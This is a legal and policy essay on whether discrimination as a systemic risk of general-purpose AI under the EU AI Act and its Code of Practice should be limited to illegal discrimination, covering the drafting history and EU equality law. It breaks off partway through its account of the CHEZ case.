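# Should discrimination as a systemic risk of general-purpose AI be limited to illegal discrimination?

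## General-purpose AI, systemic risk and the disputed word "illegal"

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act) requires the companies behind the most capable AI models to look for and reduce "systemic risks", which are roughly dangers that could affect the EU on a large scale. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes how companies can do this. Early drafts of the Code included discrimination among these risks, but only discrimination that the law already forbids. Critics objected that this left out people whom anti-discrimination law does not protect, above all the poor.

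Suppose a woman applies for a warehouse job through a staffing agency, and her CV gives the address of a homeless hostel. The agency's software uses a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to write and answer questions, to score the CV out of ten. She gets a five, but would have got a seven with an address in a comfortable suburb. She also scores badly with other employers and with a public agency that hands out training places, because their software runs on the same model. Her sex, ethnic origin and health played no part in the scores, and no law in her country forbids treating people worse because they seem poor. Is the model's tendency to give such people lower scores a systemic risk?

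### From one model to many decisions

Unlike older software that only ranked job applicants, a general-purpose AI model has no fixed task. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which carries the AI Act's definitions, describes it as a model that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many downstream systems or applications.

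The company that develops such a model and puts it on the market is its provider. Other companies, which the Act calls downstream providers, connect their products to the model over the internet or run their own copy, and add their own instructions, data and user interface. The organisation that uses the finished product in its work, like the staffing agency, is the deployer. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a legal critique of the Act, points out that a model does nothing for anyone until somebody builds it into a system.

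One round of training can therefore affect decisions by organisations that have never heard of each other, though not necessarily equally. A downstream provider might remove addresses before the model sees them, or train the model further, so two products built on the same model can score the same woman differently. Still, only the model's provider can examine it before anybody builds on it, which is a good reason to give that provider some duties of its own. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, including hiring software, but the amending law of July 2026, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, postponed them.

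### What the Act means by systemic risk

The first condition in Article 3(65)'s definition of systemic risk is that the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore changes as the most advanced models improve, which is why Carey criticises the definition as recursive.

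This part of the definition is the hardest to apply to the hostel case. A much weaker model might also mark the woman down, which would make it hard to call the risk specific to advanced capabilities. But employers let a model read applications only when it seems capable enough, so its capabilities may explain why the prejudice matters even if they don't cause it.

The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on fundamental rights, health, safety, security or society as a whole. Since foreseeable effects are enough, a provider cannot wait for victims to come forward. Harm to any one of these interests is enough, so a harm to society can qualify without violating anyone's fundamental rights. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues,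 2024) mentions an example from the literature in which subtle manipulation in political messages could swing an election without infringing any individual voter's rights.

Finally, the impact must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model through downstream products to the people they affect. The hostel case fits this requirement well. Article 3(65) does not require the harm to be unlawful.

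Article 51 determines which models come under the rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities when training has used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes this as an initial threshold that should change as algorithms and hardware improve.

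The threshold is a rough guide. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. Carey also worries that a model below the line could still pose a systemic risk in the wrong setting. One example would be a cheap, modest model that half the staffing agencies in Europe had adopted. The Commission could designate it and may consider its reach when doing so. Carey lists 10,000 registered business users among the benchmarks.

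Providers of the models that qualify have four further duties under Article 55, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level"; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model against cyberattacks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by restricting a model's access to the market and fining its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

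### Recital 110 and the missing word

None of these articles lists the systemic risks. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, comes closest to listing them. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles.

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page mentions weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and the ways in which models can cause "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies". That phrase does not include the word "illegal", but the Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) used similar wording and added "illegal".

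The recital does use "illegal" earlier, in the phrase "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". This most naturally means that content can be discriminatory without being illegal, since otherwise there would have been little point in listing both. EU lawmakers have also shown that they can specify illegal discrimination when they want to. Article 4a, which they added in July 2026, permits companies to process sensitive personal data to correct certain biases, including those likely to lead to "discrimination prohibited pursuant to Union law". Even there, the same sentence separately covers biases that harm fundamental rights.

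This is decent but inconclusive evidence that the Act's idea of discrimination as a systemic risk extends beyond illegal discrimination. Lawyers often use "discrimination" to mean the kind that the law prohibits, and a permission to handle sensitive data calls for tighter wording than a recital does. The rest of the Act gives limited help. *It's complicated* (2025), a study of how the Act deals with discrimination and algorithmic fairness, found that the Act's rules for general-purpose models are less specific than its other rules. The European Commission has published guidelines on these models, but according to its *General FAQ* page, they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

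### What a list of risks does

Because the articles are so general, much depends on the Code. *Article 56* provides for codes of practice that identify "the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level", and the European Commission's *Recital 116* page uses the term "risk taxonomy" for the result. A taxonomy here is an organised list of the risks, with their characteristics and causes.

Aviation and energy regulators don't need to start with such a list, because they already know which dangers are intolerable in their industries. Writing for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli argued in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis of the first draft, that there is no such settled knowledge about AI, which can also do damage well beyond the health and safety problems of ordinary products. The drafters therefore had to start by listing the risks.

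The final Code requires a lot of work once a provider has identified a risk. The provider writes scenarios of how the harm could come about, gathers background information, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm is. It sets criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin. If the risk is too high, the provider has to reduce it or keep the model off the market. It monitors the model after release and reports all this to the AI Office.

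In the hostel case, engineers might prepare thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in signs of poverty and compare the scores. They would have to decide how large a gap they could defend, retrain the model if the gap exceeded that limit, and watch for complaints afterwards. The Code requires none of this work if neither the Code nor the provider's own assessment identifies the risk.

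The wording of an entry matters as much as its presence. Uuk and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of 13 systemic risks from 86 academic documents, and described discrimination as "creation, perpetuation or exacerbation of inequalities and biases at a large-scale". That would plainly cover the woman in the hostel. A reference to illegal discrimination would not. (Their taxonomy records what the literature treats as systemic and takes no position on how plausible each risk is, so it cannot settle what the EU ought to list.)

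Carey objects to leaving so much to a code. Model developers help draft it and also carry out the assessments, and he expects them to favour risks they can quantify by technical means. That worry seems fair for harms to society as a whole, but less so for the hostel case, where the gap in scores is about as easy to measure as anything in the field. However, since July 2026 the Commission has had to assess whether the Code covers the Act's obligations, taking utmost account of the opinion of a board of national representatives. If the Code proves inadequate, the Commission can issue common rules.

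Putting a risk on the list does not make anyone liable for discrimination. The Code gives the woman no claim against the staffing agency or the provider, and only equality law determines whether the agency discriminated illegally. A provider that neglects a systemic risk can breach Article 55 even if no court ever finds a case of illegal discrimination. The Code likewise states that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This separation weakens one possible reason for the word "illegal", the fear that a broader category would turn lawful conduct into an offence. A broader category would still burden providers by adding to what they must investigate.

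### Who counts, what is unlawful, and what is systemic

Discrimination law forbids unequal treatment based on certain traits, such as sex or ethnic origin, which are called protected characteristics or grounds. Musical taste is not one of them, so an employer who rejects applicants for liking country music does not normally break equality law.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a model lowers an applicant's score because she is a woman. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without justification. This might happen if a model marked down applicants for career breaks and more women than men had taken one.

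The EU's equality directives use closed lists, which protect only the characteristics they name, and poverty is not one of them. An open list names some characteristics as examples and can also cover others.

Socio-economic vulnerability means being more exposed to harm, or less able to resist it or recover from it, because of one's social or economic situation. After a bad score, a well-paid applicant can wait for the next vacancy, but an applicant living in a hostel may not have the savings to do so.

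The dispute over "illegal" mixes up three questions that can be answered separately: which people count, whether their treatment must be unlawful, and what makes the harm systemic.

The word "illegal" leaves existing law to decide who is covered, which includes people with protected characteristics and excludes most others. The drafters of a code could instead write their own list of who is covered, or do without one. Equality bodies, the public institutions that help victims of discrimination, have noticed that existing law leaves some groups out. *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide from their European network, Equinet, has a section on "new, unprotected groups".

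The word "illegal" adds a further condition, which excludes some people whose characteristics the law protects. Equality law applies only in certain areas of life, and it allows some kinds of unequal effect when they are justified. A model that repeatedly cast one ethnic group as the criminals in millions of generated stories might not break any equality law, even though ethnic origin is on every list of protected characteristics. The Code could cover that harm, but not the hostel case, by keeping the list and dropping the word "illegal".

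Neither answer determines whether a harm is systemic. An employer who turns down one applicant because she is pregnant breaks the law, but the harm is not systemic. The woman in the hostel case receives low scores at one organisation after another, although the scores break no law. Whichever people the category covers, the tests in Article 3(65) are still needed to separate large-scale harms from isolated ones.

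## How the discrimination category changed from the first draft to the final Code

Independent experts appointed by the Commission produced three drafts and a final text of the Code between November 2024 and July 2025. They received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to their opening statement in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The first two drafts referred to "illegal" discrimination. In the third, the experts removed the word "illegal" but also took discrimination off the list of risks that every signatory (a company that has signed the Code) must assess.

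None of the drafts ever took effect, so the first three rows of the table show what signatories would have had to do.

| Version | Wording | Status | Consequence for a signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies" | One of six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic | Use the list to determine a model's risks, then set tiers of severity |
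| Second draft, December 2024 | "Risks from model propensities causing large-scale illegal discrimination" | One of five selected risks | Include it for every model, analyse it and define an unacceptable level |
| Third draft, March 2025 | "risk to non-discrimination" | An example in an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration" | Select it only if the model will foreseeably pose it as a systemic risk specific to high-impact capabilities |
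| Final Code, July 2025 | "non-discrimination" | An example to draw upon when listing possible risks | Assess it in full only after concluding that it is systemic |

The Code's wording on discrimination became broader, but the duty to assess it became weaker. Under the December 2024 draft, every signatory had to assess large-scale discrimination by ethnic origin, at least where it was illegal, but did not have to assess bias against people in homeless hostels. Under the final Code, providers judge whether to assess either.

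### Two drafts with the word "illegal"

In the European Commission's first draft, the entry is titled "Large-scale discrimination", and "illegal" appears only in the line underneath. The rest of that line follows Recital 110. Adding "illegal" to the recital's wording is awkward, because it is hard to say what illegal discrimination against a society would be. The entry does not explain the addition.

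The draft also listed "bias", without any adjective, among the "dangerous model propensities" that can cause systemic risk. A propensity is a tendency rather than a capability, so a model may be able to judge warehouse applicants fairly and still tend to prefer those with expensive addresses. A provider that discovered this tendency would have found a listed cause of systemic risk, but none of the listed risks would have covered the resulting harm. The provider could have added one, since the draft allowed signatories to identify further risks, including large-scale harm to economic security or to society as a whole.

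At this stage the drafters were still asking for advice on what makes a risk systemic. A month later they offered some criteria in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Besides the Act's definition, they considered how quickly a harm spreads, whether it sets off other harms and whether anyone can reverse it. They also asked practical questions, such as whether a model's provider can meaningfully assess the risk. They kept discrimination as one of five selected risks, so they evidently thought it met these criteria well enough. The draft still commits signatories to treating illegal discrimination as a systemic risk, although some commentators date the demotion to this draft.

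The examples in the new entry were the widespread use of models in important automated decisions and the transfer of discriminatory patterns from a model to many downstream products. Together, these come close to describing the hostel case, which was excluded only because both examples included the word "illegal".

Two notes narrowed the category further. One excluded the lawful exercise of freedom of expression and freedom of the arts and sciences. The word "illegal" had already excluded the generated stories that cast one ethnic group as criminals, but this note would probably have excluded them anyway.

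The other note excluded intentional misuse. If a chain of letting agents told a model to turn away everyone of a certain ethnic origin, that could be illegal discrimination on a large scale, but it would come from the agents' decision rather than a tendency of the model. The exclusion makes sense in a category about propensities, although a provider could still help by training its model to refuse such instructions.

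For each selected risk, signatories would have had to define and justify at least one tier at which the risk became unacceptable. Doing this for illegal discrimination would have been uncomfortable, because a company that set the unacceptable level anywhere above zero would have been describing some unlawful treatment as tolerable.

The second draft allowed for bias that breaks no law through its additional risks, which included harm from "model malfunction or bias" and large-scale effects on fundamental rights or economic stability. It is unclear how far signatories had to consider these risks. In one passage they "commit to considering" them, and in another they are only "invited to draw from" them.

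### The demotion of March 2025

The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The experts cut the selected risks to four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They said that other laws and other parts of the AI Act dealt better with some of the removed risks. Civil society groups protested in a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), that considering risks to fundamental rights had become voluntary.

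The European Commission's third draft made assessing discrimination nearly, but not entirely, "voluntary". It said that a signatory "shall additionally select" another systemic risk if it can reasonably foresee that its model will pose that risk and the risk is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The provider was the first to judge whether these conditions held. In doing so, it had to consider the appendix that mentioned non-discrimination, but only "as appropriate".

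The demotion would also have affected how providers measured the risk. Signatories would have had to use their best efforts to express their estimates through quantitative indicators for the four selected risks, but not for discrimination.

The phrase "risk to non-discrimination" presumably means a threat to people's right not to suffer discrimination. The drafters placed it under fundamental rights, next to privacy and freedom of expression. A cautious company lawyer could argue that this right extends only as far as the law does, so the category still covers only illegal discrimination even without the word "illegal". The new wording allows that reading but, unlike the December wording, does not require it.

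When the drafters removed discrimination from the main list in this draft, they also made a change that attracted less attention, adding a reference to "exploitation of people based on protected characteristics" to the entry on harmful manipulation. The December version of that entry had not mentioned such characteristics.

### Appendix 1 of the final Code

Appendix 1 of the final safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) first lists five types of risk, which match the interests that the Act's definition protects. It then gives a long list of examples, from major accidents to "non-human welfare". "Non-discrimination" appears between freedom of expression and privacy, without the word "illegal".

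In March, the examples were listed under particular types of risk, but they no longer are. A provider could therefore treat bias against poor people as a threat to fundamental rights, to society as a whole, or both. "Economic security" is also among the examples, so if a model keeps people who live in hostels from getting jobs, a provider could list that as a risk to their economic security without deciding what "non-discrimination" means.

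The appendix then covers the nature and sources of systemic risks. One source is "discriminatory bias", which the entry does not tie to the law or protected characteristics. Two lines later, the appendix lists "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to legal duties or to people's legally protected interests. Since the drafters listed a tendency to disregard the law separately, they probably did not mean "discriminatory bias" to cover only unlawful bias. This isn't conclusive, because the listed tendencies can overlap.

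The final text also restored some of the emphasis on fundamental rights in its sources of systemic risk. It lists capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement" of fundamental rights, and gives disregard for those rights as an example of misalignment with human values. Neither phrase was in the March draft.

The last part of the appendix lists the same four specified systemic risks as in March, and discrimination is not one of them. The entry on harmful manipulation still mentions "exploitation based on protected characteristics", which might apply to a model that identified elderly users and persuaded them to make bad investments.

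A model that manipulated people because they are poor, such as people in debt, could also qualify, because the Code's glossary says that "including", the word before this phrase, introduces examples and not a complete list. But the entry is about distorting what people believe or do, so it doesn't help the woman in the hostel, since a model that gives her application a five has not manipulated her.

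### The hostel case under Measures 2.1, 2.2 and 4.1

Measure 2.1 governs how a provider identifies systemic risks. The provider must treat the four specified risks as identified, while all other risks go through three steps, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page sets out in full.

The provider first lists risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. It "will draw upon" the examples in Appendix 1, which is firmer wording than the March draft's "potential consideration". It must also consider published research, incidents, what it knows about its own and similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office. A provider that never considered discrimination would have trouble showing that it had followed this step.

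But a provider can draw upon an example without copying it onto the list, and the measure doesn't require the provider to go through the groups that might suffer. A provider could write down "non-discrimination", take it to mean sex, ethnic origin and the other usual characteristics, and never consider poverty. The hostel case would then be left out without anyone deciding to exclude it.

If the provider lists bias against poor people, it must analyse the nature and sources of the risk. The sources are easy to find and include discriminatory bias, the number of people and businesses using the model, and the vulnerability of the social environment the model affects.

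The nature of the risk is harder. Appendix 1 has three essential characteristics, which repeat the Act's definition, and six contributing ones. The hostel case has several of the contributing characteristics:

- The harm grows with the model's reach, since each new employer that uses the model is one more place where the woman scores badly.
- It can build on itself. Without a job she can't afford to leave the hostel, so her next application carries the same address.
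- It can spread quickly, because one update to a model can change the scores in every product that runs on it.
- Whether it grows with the model's capabilities is uncertain. A more capable model might be less prejudiced, or it might be better at detecting poverty from small clues.

None of this is enough if the risk lacks an essential characteristic, and it is doubtful whether discrimination is specific to high-impact capabilities. In the last of the three steps, the provider decides from its analysis which risks are systemic. It may drop discrimination if it concludes that weaker models show the same bias and that the risk is therefore not specific to those capabilities. This is the most important point in the process at which a risk can be dropped, because the later measures apply only to risks that the provider has identified.

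The provider can less easily argue that the problem lies in the staffing agency's software. The chapter's recitals state that an assessment should include software into which others may integrate the model, as far as this is reasonably foreseeable. Signatories should also interpret Appendix 1 in good faith when in doubt, and the recitals invoke the precautionary principle where scientific data are incomplete. These passages favour keeping a doubtful risk on the list but don't require providers to do so.

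Measure 2.2 requires scenarios of harm for each risk that a provider identifies as systemic. The number and detail of the scenarios need only be "appropriate", so a provider can leave out poverty at this stage too. It might identify discrimination as a systemic risk but write one scenario about women in engineering and another about ethnic minorities seeking loans. Its tests would then follow those scenarios. The final Code does suggest consulting communities, including vulnerable groups, when gathering information about an identified risk. A provider that did this at a homeless hostel would probably soon hear about problems involving addresses.

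Measure 4.1 then requires the provider to describe and justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The standard method is to define measurable tiers by what the model can do, including at least one tier it has not yet reached. This works for cyberattacks, where a provider can test how difficult an attack the model can carry out. It works poorly for the hostel case, where the problem is what the model tends to do, not what it can do.

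The measure lets the provider use "other appropriate" criteria if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the specified four. For example, the provider could accept an average difference of up to half a point out of ten between the scores of applications that differ only in signs of poverty.

Even half a point can decide whether an applicant gets an interview. If the agency interviews everyone who scores at least seven, an applicant who deserved exactly seven but gets 6.5 is left out. The provider must justify its limit and add a safety margin, but it chooses the limit itself. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, made the same general point about the final Code, which lets providers decide what level of risk is acceptable. CSET added that fixing the criteria in advance at least prevents providers from relaxing them just before a release.

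A decision to drop the risk need not be permanent. Signatories repeat the full process before they place a new model on the market, and again if, for instance, people's use of the model changes materially or a serious incident occurs. They can reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. They must normally send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months.

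However, incident reports are unlikely to bring the hostel case back into consideration. The woman sees only that she was rejected, not that she would have scored seven with a different address, so she has nothing to report. Researchers who run paired tests are more likely to find the pattern.

### What signatories report and publish

Signatories explain their choices to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. Measure 7.3 requires them to describe how they identified risks of the five types, and to describe and justify the systemic risks they found. It does not expressly require a reason for each risk they considered and rejected, so a provider could describe a sensible process without explaining why bias against poor people is missing from the results.

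The public sees less than the AI Office. The second draft would have required signatories to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, or equivalent documents, with redactions. In March 2025, the drafters weakened this to require publication only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Under the final Code, CSET explains, signatories need to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions. CSET regretted this because it reduces outside scrutiny. The effect is particularly strong for a risk like discrimination, because the most interesting fact may be that a provider left it out.

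Companies can publish more than they have to. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a framework based on the Code might look like. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote this template from the point of view of an imaginary developer. The developer always selects the four specified risks and chooses others by criteria such as their link to advanced capabilities and their impact at scale.

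The template's section on identifying risks lists "bias" among the model propensities to consider. Its examples of possible risks include risks to freedom of expression, non-human welfare and economic security, but not to non-discrimination. However, the imaginary developer promises to state which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. That would answer the question about the hostel case, and it is more than Measure 7.3 expressly requires.

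The template shows how easily a company could write a serious-looking framework that does not treat discrimination as a separate risk. It is not evidence of what real signatories do, and METR notes that it may not fully follow the Code and does not necessarily represent the organisation's ideal.

Evidence that a signatory treats discrimination as a systemic risk would have to show that the company identified it under Measure 2.1, set a limit under Measure 4.1, and made the model's release depend on meeting that limit. A chart of bias test results in a report on a new model would not be enough, since a company may run such tests as ordinary quality control and release the model whatever the results. Neither the Code nor METR's template can establish whether any signatory has taken these steps for discrimination in general, let alone for bias against the poor.

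### Enforcement and possible changes to the list

Since its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to act against any provider of a qualifying model, including those that did not sign the Code. When the final text appeared, CSET reported that Meta had refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had expressed support. The drafters had no power to remove discrimination from the Act when they took it off the Code's mandatory list. In the preamble to all three drafts, they noted that a gap in the Code would not relieve providers of their responsibility for systemic risks.

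Enforcement seems more likely to make providers consider discrimination than to make them agree that it is systemic. If a signatory assessed only the four specified risks, it would have skipped an entire part of Measure 2.1, and the AI Office should be able to object easily. But if a signatory examined bias against poor people and concluded that it was not specific to high-impact capabilities, the AI Office would have to show that this conclusion was wrong under a definition that experts interpret differently.

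A revision of the Code could restore discrimination to the mandatory list. In the third draft, the experts recommended a full review every two years, and when the final version came out, the safety chapter's chairs again suggested regular reviews, for example every two years. A two-year cycle starting in July 2025 would put the first review in mid-2027. The experts also proposed faster emergency updates, but these were meant for imminent threats of large-scale, irreversible harm, a description that hardly fits a gradual accumulation of low scores. According to the third draft, each signatory would also have to sign any update itself.

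In a note in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the list of risks might ultimately belong in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for all providers, whether or not they have signed the Code. Such a list would address more providers than the Code does, though the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

The easiest change, which would need no new list, would be for the AI Office to issue a short notice about how models score applicants who seem poor. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take into account relevant information that the AI Office sends them or publishes when they compile their possible risks, so the notice would make the subject hard to overlook. A signatory could still decide that the risk was not systemic, but only after considering it.

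The Commission could also narrow the obligations. In their statement on the final chapter, the chairs urged it to declare, as an enforcement priority, that the obligations cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They were concerned about the number of models covered, not about discrimination. But this declaration would give a provider a simple reason to drop the hostel case whenever an older, weaker model showed the same bias.

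## What counts as illegal discrimination in EU law

A letting agency that turns a man away because he is Roma breaks EU law. No EU equality directive forbids the agency from turning him away because he is 58, although it could not normally refuse him a job for that reason. If the agency demands a deposit that few Roma applicants can afford, whether the demand is lawful depends on how good the agency's reasons are.

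Whether discrimination is illegal therefore depends on the characteristic it is based on, the area of life it occurs in and the justification for it. The first two drafts of the Code proposed that providers assess "large-scale illegal discrimination". To do this, a provider would have needed to know all three things about decisions that other people make with its model.

### Which characteristics count, and in which fields

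Most of the relevant law is in four directives, which are EU laws that each Member State has to turn into national law. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (Roy and Papadopoulos, 2025), a paper on measuring fairness between richer and poorer people, lists them. The table shows which directive covers each characteristic in each field, with a dash where none of the four does.

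| Characteristic | Work and vocational training | Social protection, including healthcare | Education | Goods and services, including housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | 2000/43 | 2000/43 | 2000/43 | 2000/43 |
| Sex | 2006/54 | In part (2006/54) | – | 2004/113 |
| Religion or belief | 2000/78 | – | – | – |
| Disability | 2000/78 | – | – | – |
| Age | 2000/78 | – | – | – |
| Sexual orientation | 2000/78 | – | – | – |
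| Poverty or socio-economic status | – | – | – | – |

The partial entry for sex refers to work-related schemes such as company pensions. An older directive, from 1979, deals with state social security.

Only racial or ethnic origin is protected in every field. A gym can turn away a customer for being gay, or a private school can reject a pupil for his religion, without breaching any of these directives. National law may still forbid it, because the directives set only a minimum. None of the directives prohibits discrimination against people for being poor (bottom row), although some Member States' laws do.

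The EU's Court of Justice interprets the fields broadly. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), a review of the two directives from 2000, "work" includes self-employment, and renting out social housing at below-market rents can count as a service. But policing and migration control fall outside both directives. The generated stories that cast one ethnic group as criminals most likely do too, since a story doesn't decide anyone's job, schooling, benefits or purchases. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled in May 2025 that stigmatising online articles about Roma amounted to ethnic harassment, but the Commission notes that this case went beyond the directives' scope.

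The Court interprets the protected characteristics more strictly. "Religion or belief" does not cover political or trade union opinions, or artistic, sporting or aesthetic preferences. In June 2026 the Court ruled that an Italian officer who refused a compulsory vaccination had expressed an opinion about public health policy, not a belief.

### The proposed directive of 2008

In July 2008 the Commission proposed a "horizontal" equal treatment directive that would extend protection on grounds of religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation to social protection, education, and goods and services. This would fill twelve of the empty cells. The proposal had still not become law in July 2026, when the Commission published its review. The review describes these four characteristics as protected only in employment and vocational training.

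The obstacle is that every government has to agree, and the European Parliament must also consent. The Council of the European Union's November 2025 progress report, *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment*, recorded that a very large majority of governments supported the latest text but three still had general reservations. The report does not name the three. In June 2025, Agence Europe's *Italy, Germany and Czech Republic still reject adoption of ‘anti-discrimination’ directive* had identified the main opponents. The objections described in the Council's report concern cost, legal clarity and national powers. One government wanted to remove social protection and education from the text, which would leave eight of the twelve cells empty.

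The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, but decided in October to keep it. It explained in a letter to ministers that the Parliament and most governments supported the proposal, and that it was now a priority for 2026. Cyprus, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of that year, hoped for an agreement if the Member States allowed one, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council wants to focus on fight against poverty*. *The EU's Horizontal Equal Treatment Directive* (Devuyst, 2025) recommends that willing states go ahead without the others through "enhanced cooperation", a procedure for adopting EU rules that bind only the participating countries.

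The proposal would extend protection to new fields but would not add any protected characteristics, so even a unanimous vote would leave the bottom row of the table empty. Some poor people might still benefit indirectly. If the ban on disability discrimination covered housing, a landlord's refusal to accept tenants on benefits could be indirect discrimination against disabled people, who might then challenge it.

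### The open lists in the Charter and the Convention

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal rank as the EU's treaties, is much broader than the directives. Article 21 prohibits discrimination based on "any ground such as" social origin, property and birth, among others. Social origin roughly means the class a person comes from, and property means wealth or the lack of it. Neither fits a hostel address perfectly, but both are much closer than any ground in the directives.

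*It's complicated* reads Article 21 as covering only the characteristics it names. Roy and Papadopoulos treat the list as open, which seems the better reading because Article 21 introduces the list with "such as".

However, Article 51 limits the Charter's application to EU institutions, and to Member States when they implement EU law. A private staffing agency is neither an EU institution nor a Member State, and a town council that allocates training places under purely national rules may not be implementing EU law. Without this limit, Article 21 would let EU judges review almost any distinction in national law, even in areas where the Member States never gave the EU any powers. Article 51 accordingly adds that the Charter gives the EU no new powers.

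*It's complicated* explains that Charter rights can affect disputes between private parties when an EU law gives expression to a general principle such as non-discrimination. Directive 2000/43 does this for ethnic origin, but no general equality directive does it for property or social origin.

Article 51 limits who has to obey the Charter, not what the right to non-discrimination covers. The Commission is an EU institution, so the Charter binds it when it enforces the AI Act. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights without referring to the four directives. One could therefore reasonably argue that a model that disadvantages people by social origin threatens a fundamental right, even if nobody could sue the staffing agency under Article 21, though no court has to accept that argument.

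The European Convention on Human Rights is a separate treaty that binds all EU Member States and many other European countries. Its Article 14 also names social origin and property, and the list ends with "other status", which allows the European Court of Human Rights to recognise further characteristics. But people can bring claims before the Court only against states, so the Convention has at most an indirect effect on companies. Article 14 applies only in connection with another Convention right, such as respect for the home.

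In 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that homelessness could be an "other status" under Article 14. The case concerned a man who had lost a disability supplement to his benefits when he became homeless. His claim still failed, because the judges accepted the government's reasons for withholding the supplement. An open list of characteristics can therefore cover homelessness, but a government can still justify treating homeless people differently.

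### Why judges do not add characteristics to the directives

Could judges simply read the Charter's open list into the directives? The Court of Justice has repeatedly refused.

In *Chacón Navas* (2006), the Court of Justice held that the list of characteristics in Directive 2000/78 is exhaustive, so judges may not extend it by analogy, even by invoking the general principle of equality. A Spanish catering company had dismissed Sonia Chacón Navas in 2004 when she had been off sick for more than seven months. The Spanish court asked whether sickness counted as a disability and, if not, whether it could be added to the list. The Court of Justice ruled that sickness is not the same as disability and could not be added.

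Karsten Kaltoft had worked as a childminder for a Danish municipality for 15 years when it dismissed him. The municipality said there were fewer children to look after, but he believed the real reason was his obesity. In *Kaltoft* (2014), the Court found no general principle of EU law against discrimination on grounds of obesity and again refused to extend the directive. However, it held that his obesity could count as a disability if it involved a lasting impairment that hindered him from working on equal terms with others.

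The refusal makes constitutional sense because a court that added characteristics by analogy would bypass two conditions in Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the legal basis for such directives. Article 19 lists the characteristics on which the EU may legislate, which do not include poverty, and it requires unanimity for that legislation.

The Court confirmed in 2024, in a case about differences between professional categories, that the list of protected characteristics in Directive 2000/78 is exhaustive. According to the European Commission, the Court has also held that combining characteristics does not create a new category of discrimination when none of them establishes discrimination by itself. A newer directive on equal pay recognises combinations, but only of sex with other characteristics that the directives already protect, so it does not cover the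 combination of sex and poverty.

This leaves the route that the Court pointed out to Kaltoft, which is to connect an unprotected characteristic to a protected one.

### *CHEZ* and the electricity meters

Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. In 1999 and 2000 the electricity company CHEZ installed the district's meters on concrete pylons, six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts it put them at 1.70 metres. CHEZ said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Nikolova thought her bills were too high, but she could not read her meter to check them.

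Bulgaria's equality commission eventually decided that CHEZ had discriminated against her on the basis of her "personal situation", a category in Bulgarian law, because of where her shop was. The EU directives have no such category, so in the resulting judgment, *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the case as one about ethnic origin.

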